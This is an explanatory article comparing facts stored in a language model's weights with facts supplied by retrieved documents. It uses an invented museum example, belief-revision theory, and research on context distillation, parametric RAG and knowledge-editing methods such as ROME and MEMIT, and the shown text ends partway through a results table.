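# Facts in the weights and facts in documents: how AI systems that give the same answers differ

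## Two places where a language model can hold a fact

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, calculating at each step which piece is likely to come next. When a user asks it who wrote *The Sun Also Rises*, the answer can come from two places. Training may have stored the fact in the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations. Or the model's input may include a page about Ernest Hemingway along with the question, because the user pasted it or a search program fetched it. Many systems combine the two, and a correct answer reads the same either way. The source matters when the fact changes, when a document contradicts the training, or when somebody wants a mistake corrected.

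The Kestle Museum, an invented example, lists Joan Abbott as its director on its staff page. Under the museum's rules, the director signs loan agreements, the contracts by which the museum lends out works. Neither text mentions Abbott and loan agreements together. A developer builds two systems to answer questions about the museum. The first, a weights-based system, is a model trained on the staff page and the rules that answers with no document in view. The second, a retrieval-based system, is a model whose training data contained nothing about the museum, along with a search program that supplies the relevant pages with each question. Both systems name Abbott as the director and as the person who signs loan agreements. The retrieval-based system also has weights, which it needs to read the pages, so the comparison is between weights alone and weights with documents.

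### What training leaves in the weights

A model weight is a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training, according to California's frontier AI statute (as published by Counsel Stack). A large model has billions of weights. It uses them in a fixed series of calculations that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, a program runs these calculations on existing text and, at each position, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

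A language model learns facts into its weights during training because some tokens are hard to predict without them. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a sentence about the currency of the United Kingdom with one word blanked out. BERT, an early language model, correctly fills in "pound". They described such knowledge as implicit in the parameters, which makes it difficult to determine what a network holds and where.

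Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on templated biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They tested the models on templates that had not been used for that person in training, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Performance then plateaued for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, while the models formed the internal circuits that connect a name to its attributes. The models learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. The main model had just 44 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so the timings will not carry over to a commercial system, but the three phases appeared across model sizes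 and training settings.

The same experiment relies on a distinction between knowing a fact and memorising a sentence. A model that has memorised "Paris is the capital of France" can reproduce those words, but knowing the fact means being able to use it in other wordings, which requires training on varied text. The developer of the weights-based museum system would therefore do better to train on many reworded copies of a staff page than on a single version. Frequent repetition does not guarantee that a model will keep a fact. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of models at successive points in their training, reports that they gained and lost facts throughout. The losses included some facts that the training data repeated more than a thousand times, and the gains included some that it contained ten times or fewer.

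Researchers ask questions closed-book to find out what the weights hold. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for instance, the model receives only the question, without sources or tools. The facts a model can state under these conditions make up its parametric memory.

How much a closed-book test finds depends on how the questions are asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between facts a model has encoded and facts it knows, which ordinary accuracy scores do not separate. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. It counts as known only if the model answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction. The directions matter because a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but fail to name the band when given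 the venue. On 2,150 facts, the strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Across all the models in the study, reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but that the model could not recall directly. Developers tend to give Wikipedia priority in training, so near-complete encoding should not be expected for a small museum's paperwork. The more general lesson is that a model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it.

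### How a retrieval system supplies documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) divides the standard procedure into an indexing phase, which runs before anyone asks a question, and an answering phase, which runs for each one.

To build an index, a program first splits the documents into passages short enough to search and to read in bulk. Lewis and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. The question-answering system in *Wnuan* (2026), which uses a company's own files, has 8,573 source files and 597,574 passages, about 70 per file. A separate neural network then embeds each passage, turning it into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.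 The passages and their vectors together form the index.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and looks for the passages with the nearest vectors. Many systems add a second search method or a second round of ranking. *Wnuan* takes 30 candidates from a search on matching words and 30 from a search on vectors, merges the two rankings and keeps five passages. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, fetched 100 candidates by vector and used another model to improve their order. If the Kestle staff page ranks sixth and the system keeps five passages, the model answers the question without seeing that page.

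The system then places the surviving passages in the model's context, the text the model receives along with the question. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether the documents of a RAG system count as external memory or contextual memory. It is simplest to distinguish the index, where a passage sits permanently, from the context, which the passage enters only when a search selects it.

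Last, the model generates an answer using the same weights and next-token calculation as before, but with a different input. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the probability that the model computes as P(y | c, q; θ), the probability of an answer y given the context c, the question q and the weights θ. The formula includes the weights whether or not there is a document.

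Lewis and colleagues set the calculation up a little differently. Where x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved passage, their basic model computes

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

and the sum runs over the top few passages, typically five or ten. The first factor comes from the retriever. It multiplies the question's vector with the passage's vector, and the larger the product, the larger the share of probability that the passage receives. The second factor comes from the generator, the language model proper, and is the probability of the answer when the model reads that one passage with the question.

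Suppose a user asks who directs the Kestle Museum, and the search returns two passages: the staff page, with a probability of 0.8, and an exhibition notice that doesn't mention the director, with a probability of 0.2. The generator gives "Joan Abbott" a probability of 0.95 when it reads the staff page and 0.05 when it reads the notice. The total probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. Because the notice doesn't help, the 0.05 reflects the weights, which in this system hold nothing about the Kestle Museum. For a famous museum, this probability could be close to 1.

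Guu and colleagues had published the same sum three months earlier, in a system that filled in blanks and copied its answers word for word from documents. Lewis and colleagues applied it to a model that writes its answers freely. They also gave the field its standard terms, calling the generator's weights the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. Their results supported using both. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, their system answered 44.5% correctly with a generator of 400 million parameters, while a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters reached 34.5%. Replacing the index also updates the system without further training.

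Most systems now skip the sum and join the passages into one context, as in the formula of Tang and colleagues. This helps with the museum example, because finding out who signs loan agreements requires both the staff page and the rules, and each term in the 2020 sum uses only one passage.

### Where a given fact lies

A fact that the system can use may be only in the model's weights, only in the indexed documents, or in both. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) draw this as two overlapping circles in *Zero-RAG*. Where a given fact is stored can differ between models, and it can change after a new training run or when new files are added.

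When the index has no passage on a fact, a retrieval system can get that fact only from its weights. The same is true for a given question when the search fails to find the passage. Lewis and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, their retrieval system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy phrases from its passages would have scored zero on these questions.

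Most organisations install retrieval to supply facts that are only in the documents, such as the contents of internal files and anything that happened after training ended. Tang and colleagues built test questions from such recent facts, so that a right answer could not come from memory. The retrieval-based museum system also relies on its documents for facts about the Kestle Museum, because its model's training data contained nothing about the museum.

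Developers can put facts from documents into a model's weights. Tang and colleagues examined a technique that turns each document into a small set of extra weights, which are added to the model in place of the text. The extra weights alone did not consistently beat ordinary retrieval, and using them together with the text worked best. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a related method in which a model that reads retrieved evidence teaches a copy that does not. The copy's added memory is trained to reproduce the difference the evidence made. Developers can also do the opposite and train a model to leave facts out of its weights.

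Many facts lie in both places. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that retrieved documents commonly overlap with the training data, since the collections people search often cover the sources that developers trained on. Wikipedia is the obvious example. Luo and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 four Wikipedia-based tests without any documents, and it answered between 16% and 81% of the questions, depending on the test. They then trained a model to cope with irrelevant passages, added a filter that skips retrieval for questions the model can already answer, and deleted the 30% of Wikipedia sentences that it seemed to know. Average accuracy fell by less than two points.

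Lewis and colleagues found the overlap within a single answer. Their system was writing a quiz clue about Hemingway from five retrieved passages, using a variant of the method that can draw on a different passage for each token. One passage had by far the most influence on the first word of each book title, but no passage had much influence on the rest of the title. When the researchers gave the opening words to the generator without the index, it still completed *The Sun Also Rises*. The passage had prompted the title, which the generator then completed from its weights.

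But not every page in the training data becomes a fact in the weights. Fang and colleagues trained models on a collection of text and then let them search that same collection. If training had extracted everything, searching would have added nothing. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, searching helped as much as multiplying the training computation by almost five on average, and by 2.9 for the largest model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison between searching text the model had trained on and searching text that was new to it. The familiar text gave 72–92% of the benefit of the new text. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger models retain more, but the failures of recall in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 suggest that even large models can't state everything they were trained on. The search index therefore overlaps more with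 the training data than with what the model can state.

Adding a document can change a model's accuracy even on facts it can already state. Luo and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.3 had answered correctly by itself, added the passage containing the answer, and saw accuracy drop by about 20 points. Part of that drop comes from the selection, because accuracy on those questions started at 100% and could not rise. On the full tests, plain retrieval lowered the same model's accuracy by at most about three points, and on one test raised it by a fraction of a point.

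The museum example moves into the overlap if the developer lets the weights-based system search the same staff page and rules. The system will still name Joan Abbott, and no one can tell from the answer whether the page made any difference.

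## What it means for two systems to answer alike

Two systems answer alike on a set of questions if they give the same answer to every question in the set. The two museum systems answer alike on the questions of who directs the Kestle Museum and who signs its loan agreements. If we add a question that they answer differently, they no longer answer alike on the set, and adding more questions cannot change that.

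The definition needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Tang and colleagues describe one system that answers in two words and another that states the same fact in a full sentence. F1, a common score based on word overlap, was 1.0 for the short answer and 0.33 for the long one. Both answers passed a check for whether they contained the correct fact. That check suits a comparison of which facts two systems can supply. A stricter rule, which some training methods use, requires the systems to assign the same probability to every possible answer.

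Two systems can get the same score on a test without answering alike. If each gets 86% of the questions right, they could miss different ones and disagree on as many as 28%.

Suppose a registrar at another museum tests both systems before she borrows a painting. She starts with the two direct questions, and the systems agree. Next she asks about a consequence, such as whose signature to look for on the contract for this painting. One system may fail to apply the general rule to this case. Then she challenges the answers, insisting that she has a letter from a different director. The retrieval-based system has the staff page in its context, while the weights-based system has no text to check her claim against, so one may change its answer sooner than the other. Finally, she tells them that Joan Abbott has left and Peter Lund is now the director. The systems may then disagree about who should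 sign. If she had stopped at any stage, her verdict would have been correct for the questions she had asked so far.

She put the new information into her question. The Kestle Museum could instead change the systems by replacing the staff page in the index and training the weights-based model further. The systems might then give different answers to the original two questions, on which they used to agree.

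### Belief bases and belief sets

Philosophers and computer scientists have a theory of such changes, called belief revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the dominant version is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The model represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Formally, a set of sentences K is a belief set when K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K.

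All members of a belief set have equal status, although many are included only because they follow from others. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also logically committed to "Either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". Nobody holds the second belief independently of the first, and a person who stopped believing that Shakespeare wrote the play would have no reason to keep it.

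The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much of the work on belief bases, an alternative that records this difference. A belief base contains the sentences a person holds in their own right and normally leaves out their consequences. Changes apply to the base, and a consequence disappears when the base no longer supports it. *Choice revision on belief bases* (Zhang, 2018) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which the base contains what someone actually believes and the belief set contains what that person is committed to believing.

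Different bases can have the same consequences. Two bases A and B are statically equivalent if Cn(A) = Cn(B), which means they currently support the same beliefs. They are dynamically equivalent if they also support the same beliefs after any given change.

### Abe and Bob

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show that static equivalence does not guarantee dynamic equivalence. Let p be the sentence that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and q the sentence that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for the proposal. Abe's belief base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p↔q}, where p↔q means that Ms Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if her party supports it.

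Abe and Bob have the same beliefs. Bob can derive q from his two sentences, and Abe can derive p↔q from his, since two true sentences have the same truth value. They give the same answers when asked whether the party will support the proposal or how Ms Smith will vote.

Both now learn that the party will not support the proposal. To revise his beliefs, each first gives up p and then adds its negation, ¬p. In giving up p, each keeps as much of his base as he can without implying p, which leaves only one option, {q} for Abe and {p↔q} for Bob. Adding ¬p gives Abe {¬p, q} and Bob {¬p, p↔q}. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the proposal, but Bob now believes that she won't, because ¬q follows from ¬p and p↔q.

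The museum example has the same structure. One store of facts might contain "Joan Abbott is the director" and "Joan Abbott signs loan agreements". Another might contain "Joan Abbott is the director" and "The director signs loan agreements". Both support the same answers while Abbott is in office. If Peter Lund replaces her and only the sentence naming the director is updated, the first store still supports Abbott as the signatory, while the second supports Lund.

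The difference between Abe and Bob is not simply the difference between weights and documents. The retrieval-based system has Bob's kind of store because its index contains the staff page and the rules. But if the museum adds an old letter that names Abbott as the signatory, the index will also contain Abe's kind of sentence, and replacing the staff page will not remove it. The weights-based system could resemble either man. If its developer turned the two texts into practice questions, and one of them was "Who signs loan agreements?" with the answer "Joan Abbott", training may have linked the name directly to the task. Only experiments can settle how often trained models fail to carry a change through to its consequences.

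### Where the analogy stops

A belief base is a set of separate sentences, and someone can remove one without changing the others. Training a model, by contrast, adjusts the same weights for many facts at once, so an observer can't tell from the weights whether the model stores "Joan Abbott signs loan agreements" as a separate fact or derives it from the rule. It may do some of each, depending on the wording of the question.

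Models also fall short of logical closure. Even the strongest can fail to recall a fact they have encoded, let alone derive everything that follows from it. Levi reads a belief set as a set of commitments. On that reading, the belief set for a collection of texts is the list of answers a perfect reasoner would give from those texts. This list is a useful standard for grading a model, though it describes actual models poorly.

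The retrieval-based system's index is close to a belief base, but the language model uses its weights to draw consequences from it, and the weights may contribute facts that no change to the index will revise. The AGM model also assumes that the revised beliefs always include the new sentence, but a language model may ignore a page that contradicts its training.

The theory does describe a situation that every operator of an index will face, in which the index contradicts itself because it holds both the old and new staff pages. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, and nobody can recover the original beliefs from it. But there are many inconsistent bases, and removing the right sentence makes one consistent again. Theorists therefore distinguish external revision, which adds the new sentence before removing the old,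 from internal revision, which removes the old sentence first. An operator can update an index in either order. Between the two steps, a search will find both staff pages if the operator adds the new one first, and neither if the operator removes the old one first.

### From the same answers to the same knowledge

People who compare AI systems by their test results often rely on an argument that has three premises:

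1. The two systems give the same answers to every question in the test.
2. If so, they would give the same answers to every question on the subject.
3. Systems that would give the same answers to every question on a subject know the same things about it.

The conclusion is that the two systems know the same things. An examiner can check premise 1 directly if she compares individual answers instead of total scores. Premise 2 goes beyond the test to questions nobody has asked. Abe and Bob are a counterexample to it if the test covers only present facts. Premise 3 is a philosophical claim about what knowledge is, and no test result bears on it.

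A defender of the conclusion may reply that Abe and Bob have the same beliefs and differ only in their rules for choosing what to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that models based on belief sets treat the example this way. The belief set that Abe and Bob share contains both q and p↔q. Together these imply p, so anyone who gives up p must also give up one of them. Abe's rule gives priority to q, and Bob's gives priority to p↔q.

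This is a consistent description of Abe and Bob, but the AGM model's rules can't reproduce everything that a belief base does. They satisfy a condition called recovery, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, which means that removing a belief p from a belief set K and then adding it back restores everything that was lost. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend reveals that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader again believes that she had a son and a daughter. With a belief base, the reader does not regain those beliefs, having removed both sentences after learning that the book was a novel. An index behaves like a belief base. If an operator deletes the novel and adds a page confirming that Cleopatra had a child, the novel's other claims do not return.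 To cover such cases, the defender needs a wider class of rules than the AGM model allows.

The reply also leaves the rules unexplained. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that AGM theory requires preferences about what to keep but gives little guidance on how to obtain them. The belief base explains Abe's preference. He keeps q because he never derived it from p. To predict the systems' answers after an update, an examiner also needs to know the rules, whether or not she counts them as part of knowledge. The reply saves the conclusion by narrowing the meaning of "knowledge", but two systems with the same knowledge in this narrower sense may answer differently after an update.

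Another reply comes from functionalism, the view that a belief is defined by the part it plays in producing behaviour. On this view, reactions to change are also behaviour. Before any news arrives, someone could ask Abe and Bob, "If the party opposed the proposal, would Ms Smith vote for it?" Abe would answer yes and Bob no. So they never answered alike on a full set of questions, and the example does not count against premise 3.

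The functionalist's reply is right, and it shows that the usual argument goes wrong at premise 2. That premise is plausible only for a test that covers reactions to change, which a test of present facts does not. For language models, hypothetical questions can't fill the whole gap. Asking "If Peter Lund became director, who would sign?" puts the supposition in the model's context without changing its weights. The weights-based system might answer differently after further training on the news, and finding out requires doing that training. A claim that two AI systems are dynamically equivalent should therefore specify the updates, how each system receives them and the questions that follow.

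### Building a matched pair by context distillation

An experiment on how two systems change should start with two that answer alike. Researchers can build such a pair by context distillation. One copy of a model, the teacher, answers with a document in its context, and researchers train another copy, the student, to reproduce those answers without the document.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation to avoid repeating a long prompt. Their prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They used a list of numbers to explain why ordinary fine-tuning would not have the same effect as the prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but it does not start its next text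 with 64. Distillation came close to prompting on many of their evaluations. People who compared the two models in conversation preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

For facts in a document, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, write the objective as

minimise KL[ P(y | d, q) ‖ P̂(y | q) ]

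where q is a question, d the document and y an answer. P is the teacher's probability and P̂ the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL[P ‖ P̂] = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / P̂(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Suppose the teacher, reading the staff page, gives "Joan Abbott" a probability of 0.95 and all other names together 0.05. A student that has never seen the page gives 0.02 and 0.98, and the divergence is about 3.5. If training brings the student to 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The objective turns answering alike, in the strict sense of equal probabilities, into a quantity that training can reduce.

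Documents don't usually come with questions attached, so Padmanabhan and colleagues cut each document at the end of a sentence. The teacher predicts the next sentence with the preceding text in view, and the student predicts it without that text. After training on 5,000 synthetic news passages about changes in the world, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 15% to 44% on multiple-choice questions about them.

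Other versions of the method train for a different kind of likeness. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers without the context, and training minimises the reverse divergence, from student to teacher. The student therefore learns to produce mostly the teacher's most probable answers and few of its rarer ones. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) describes a version that also trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations, so that the two resemble each other internally as well as in their output.

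Mathematics sets a limit on how close the match can be. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the unit that modern language models repeat many times. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from the context and passes its output to a further network, whose first weight matrix is W. For a given question, let a be the attention layer's output without the document, and a′ its output with the document. Change W by

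ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

and then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The changed weights without the document now produce exactly what the original weights produce with it. In a ten-layer model, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

So for any single question, some change to the weights can replace the document. But ΔW depends on a, and a depends on the question and on the token that the model is processing. Dherin and colleagues take this to suggest that no single fixed change can reproduce a context exactly in general. They also computed the fixed change that best fitted a set of up to 100 questions. The more questions the set contained, the better the change worked on questions outside it. That test used a one-layer model on simple numerical tasks, so it doesn't show how well a fixed change could replace a document in a large model.

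In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) came close to a matched pair with real documents. They took about 200 documents from each of four collections and had the model write 30 practice questions for every test question. The student they trained was the same model with an adapter, which is a set of small matrices added to its weights. For comparison, they gave the original model the seven most relevant documents with each question. They also used HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one document, and retrieved ten paragraphs for each question. The results below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

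| Test | Distilled model, no documents | Original model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| *New York Times* articles | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Reddit posts | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 79.5% |

On direct questions, the systems score within three points of each other. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the gap widens to almost six points, and to ten points or more with the two Qwen models in the study. Whether the systems perform alike therefore depends on the kind of question. Each practice question covered only one paragraph, so training on questions that connect paragraphs might narrow the gap.

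Kujanpää and colleagues also gave the documents back to the distilled model. A model that had already learned everything in them would not have improved. Its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.5% on the Amazon reviews and from 73.7% to 82.1% on HotpotQA, although it fell slightly on the Reddit posts. So the match was incomplete even before anyone changed a fact.

### Documents as detachable weights

A distilled model differs from a retrieval system in two ways. Its facts are in the weights, and training has mixed them together, so nobody can remove one document's contribution. Parametric RAG, which Tang and colleagues examined, has only the first of these properties. It stores facts in extra weights but keeps each document's weights separate.

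*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a separate adapter for each document. Before anyone asks a question, a model paraphrases each document and writes questions and answers about it, and the document's adapter is trained on this material. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W′ = W + ABᵀ. When a question arrives, a search selects the relevant documents as usual. The system then merges their adapters into the model, which answers without seeing the text.

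A system of this kind would respond to change as a retrieval system does if separate storage were all that mattered. When Peter Lund takes over, the museum would replace the adapter for the old staff page with one trained on the new page and leave the adapter for the rules alone. As in Bob's case, the premises would be stored separately and the model would have to work out the consequence. This will help only if the model can use the adapters as well as it uses text.

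Su and colleagues reported that adapters outperformed ordinary retrieval on several tests. Tang and colleagues traced part of that advantage to the F1 score, which favours the short answers that adapters tend to produce. They repeated the comparison by checking whether each answer contained the right fact. They took 600 questions about recent facts from 300 news articles published in 2025. For these questions and two older tests that require combining facts, they gave the systems the correct passages directly, so search errors could not affect the results. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, rounded to whole percentages.

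| Test | No document | Adapters only | Text only | Adapters and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 news, single facts | 14 | 22 | 74 | 80 |
| 2025 news, combined facts | 18 | 19 | 66 | 74 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25 | 31 | 57 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | 20 | 32 | 67 | 81 |

The adapters transferred some facts, since the model did better on the single-fact news questions with them than with neither adapters nor text. But it did so much worse with the adapters than with the text that the two systems do not answer alike even before an update. Parametric RAG in its present form is therefore a poor test of dynamic equivalence, because any difference after an update could have existed before it.

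Tang and colleagues also compared the adapters with one another. Adapters from the same news article were more similar on average than adapters from different articles, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The model's internal representations of the same passages were clearly separated by article. Adapters seem to record what a passage is about but lose much of its detail. That would explain why the model uses a text better when it has both the text and the adapter.

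These results do not show that weights in general cannot hold a document's contents. Tang and colleagues trained each adapter for a single pass on one rewritten version of its document and three questions, using matrices as thin as two columns. Kujanpää and colleagues used up to 1,024 columns, far more practice questions and one adapter for a whole collection, and nearly matched retrieval on direct questions. But sharing one adapter loses the separate storage of each document that makes parametric RAG interesting. A fair test would need separate adapters as accurate as the text, and those would take a lot of storage. Even the thin adapters take 6.7 megabytes per document for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or about 6 gigabytes for 900 documents.

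Tang and colleagues rate ordinary retrieval as easy to update and parametric RAG as hard. Replacing a page of text means indexing the new version, while replacing an adapter also means generating new practice material and training again, and the result usually works only with the model it was made for. The larger problem for the Kestle Museum would be that it could replace the right adapter and still get the wrong name. To name Lund as the signatory, the model has to combine the staff page with the rules, and on the news questions that required combining facts, adapters alone improved accuracy by just one point.

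## Changing a fact in the weights and in the documents

When Peter Lund takes over from Joan Abbott, the Kestle Museum publishes a new staff page. The developer of the weights-based system has to change weights that the model also uses for every other fact it can state, so a careless change can damage its answers about other museums. The operator of the retrieval-based system has to change a file, and a careless update usually leaves Abbott's name in the index, where a search can still find it.

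### Training on the new text

The most direct way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new text. As in the original training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the new text, and p is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Suppose the model gives "Lund" a probability of 0.01 after the words "The director of the Kestle Museum is". That token adds about 4.6 to the loss. Raising its probability to 0.9 cuts the contribution to about 0.1, and because probabilities add up to one, "Abbott" becomes less likely in the same place. Nothing in the formula protects other facts or covers wordings that the new text doesn't contain.

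Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, measured both problems with a test collection called CounterFact. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They used three measures. Efficacy is how often the changed model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, in the wording used for the change. Generalisation is how often it does so for paraphrases. Specificity is how often the old answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects for which it is correct, such as other physicists.

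They fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one fact at a time. Efficacy reached 100% and generalisation 97%, but specificity fell from 83% to 10% because the new answer had spread to almost all the similar subjects. When they limited how far any weight could move, specificity rose to 79%, but generalisation dropped to 48% because the new fact often didn't carry over to other wordings.

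### Editing one association

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this choice by calculating the change instead of searching for it through training. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues, relies on a particular view of how a model looks up facts. The feed-forward layer, which follows the attention layer in each transformer block, has two weight matrices. The first, together with a simple non-linear function, produces a vector k. The second, W, turns k into another vector, v = Wk, which the block adds to its running representation of the token. On this view, k is a key that identifies a subject, v is a value that carries facts about it, and W stores the links between keys and values.

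To find which layers matter for recalling facts, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention output recovered up to 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

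An edit needs a key and a value. ROME takes the key k\* from the chosen layer at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over many short random texts placed before the name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for altering the model's general description of the subject. Finally, it solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

where the columns of K and V are the keys and values already in the store. The solution is

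Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily existing keys use each direction. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one. If C were the identity matrix, the update would have the same form as the one Dherin and colleagues derived for replacing a document on a single question.

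The formula also shows how an edit harms other facts. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Suppose keys had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) for the Kestle Museum and (1, 0) for another museum. Without C, the other museum's value would move by 80% of the change meant for the Kestle. If existing keys use the first direction four times as heavily as the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the other museum's value moves by only 38% of that change. ROME reduces the change along directions that existing keys use heavily, but it still alters the value for a subject whose key resembles the edited one.

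On GPT-J, ROME scored almost 100% for efficacy, 99% for generalisation and 79% for specificity, close to the unedited model's 83%. But Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that have no basis. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, a false claim that was not part of the edit. The researchers presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts. It changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a fact and its reverse need separate edits.

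### From one edit to thousands

A museum directory or a news service would need to change thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches and called the result MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, both methods aim to store new associations while preserving old ones. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the errors on new and old associations together and minimises the total. For one layer, the solution is

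Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R is the gap between the values they should have and the values W now returns. C₀ is the earlier matrix C, estimated from a sample of text and multiplied by a weighting factor. A larger factor preserves old facts better but stores the new ones less fully.

MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each layer contributes about the same amount. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J at once. The model then gave the new answer as its top choice for 97% of them, and for 90% when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 27%. After ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the model got 21% of the new facts right and its accuracy on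 unrelated facts fell to 1%.

Keeping a model up to date is harder than inserting 10,000 facts at once, because news keeps arriving after the first batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one after another. Some edits failed, and specificity declined continuously. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model forgot gradually at first and later collapsed, though the gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT.

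Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop the damage from building up. Their method collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then removes every other direction from the edit, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edited layer returns the same values as before for all the sampled keys. Another term in the calculation protects the keys used in previous edits. The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) after 2,000 CounterFact edits. Each score compares the new answer with the old one, so a model that chose between them at random would get 50%.

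| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| Fine-tuning | 83 | 68 | 47 |
| ROME | 64 | 61 | 49 |
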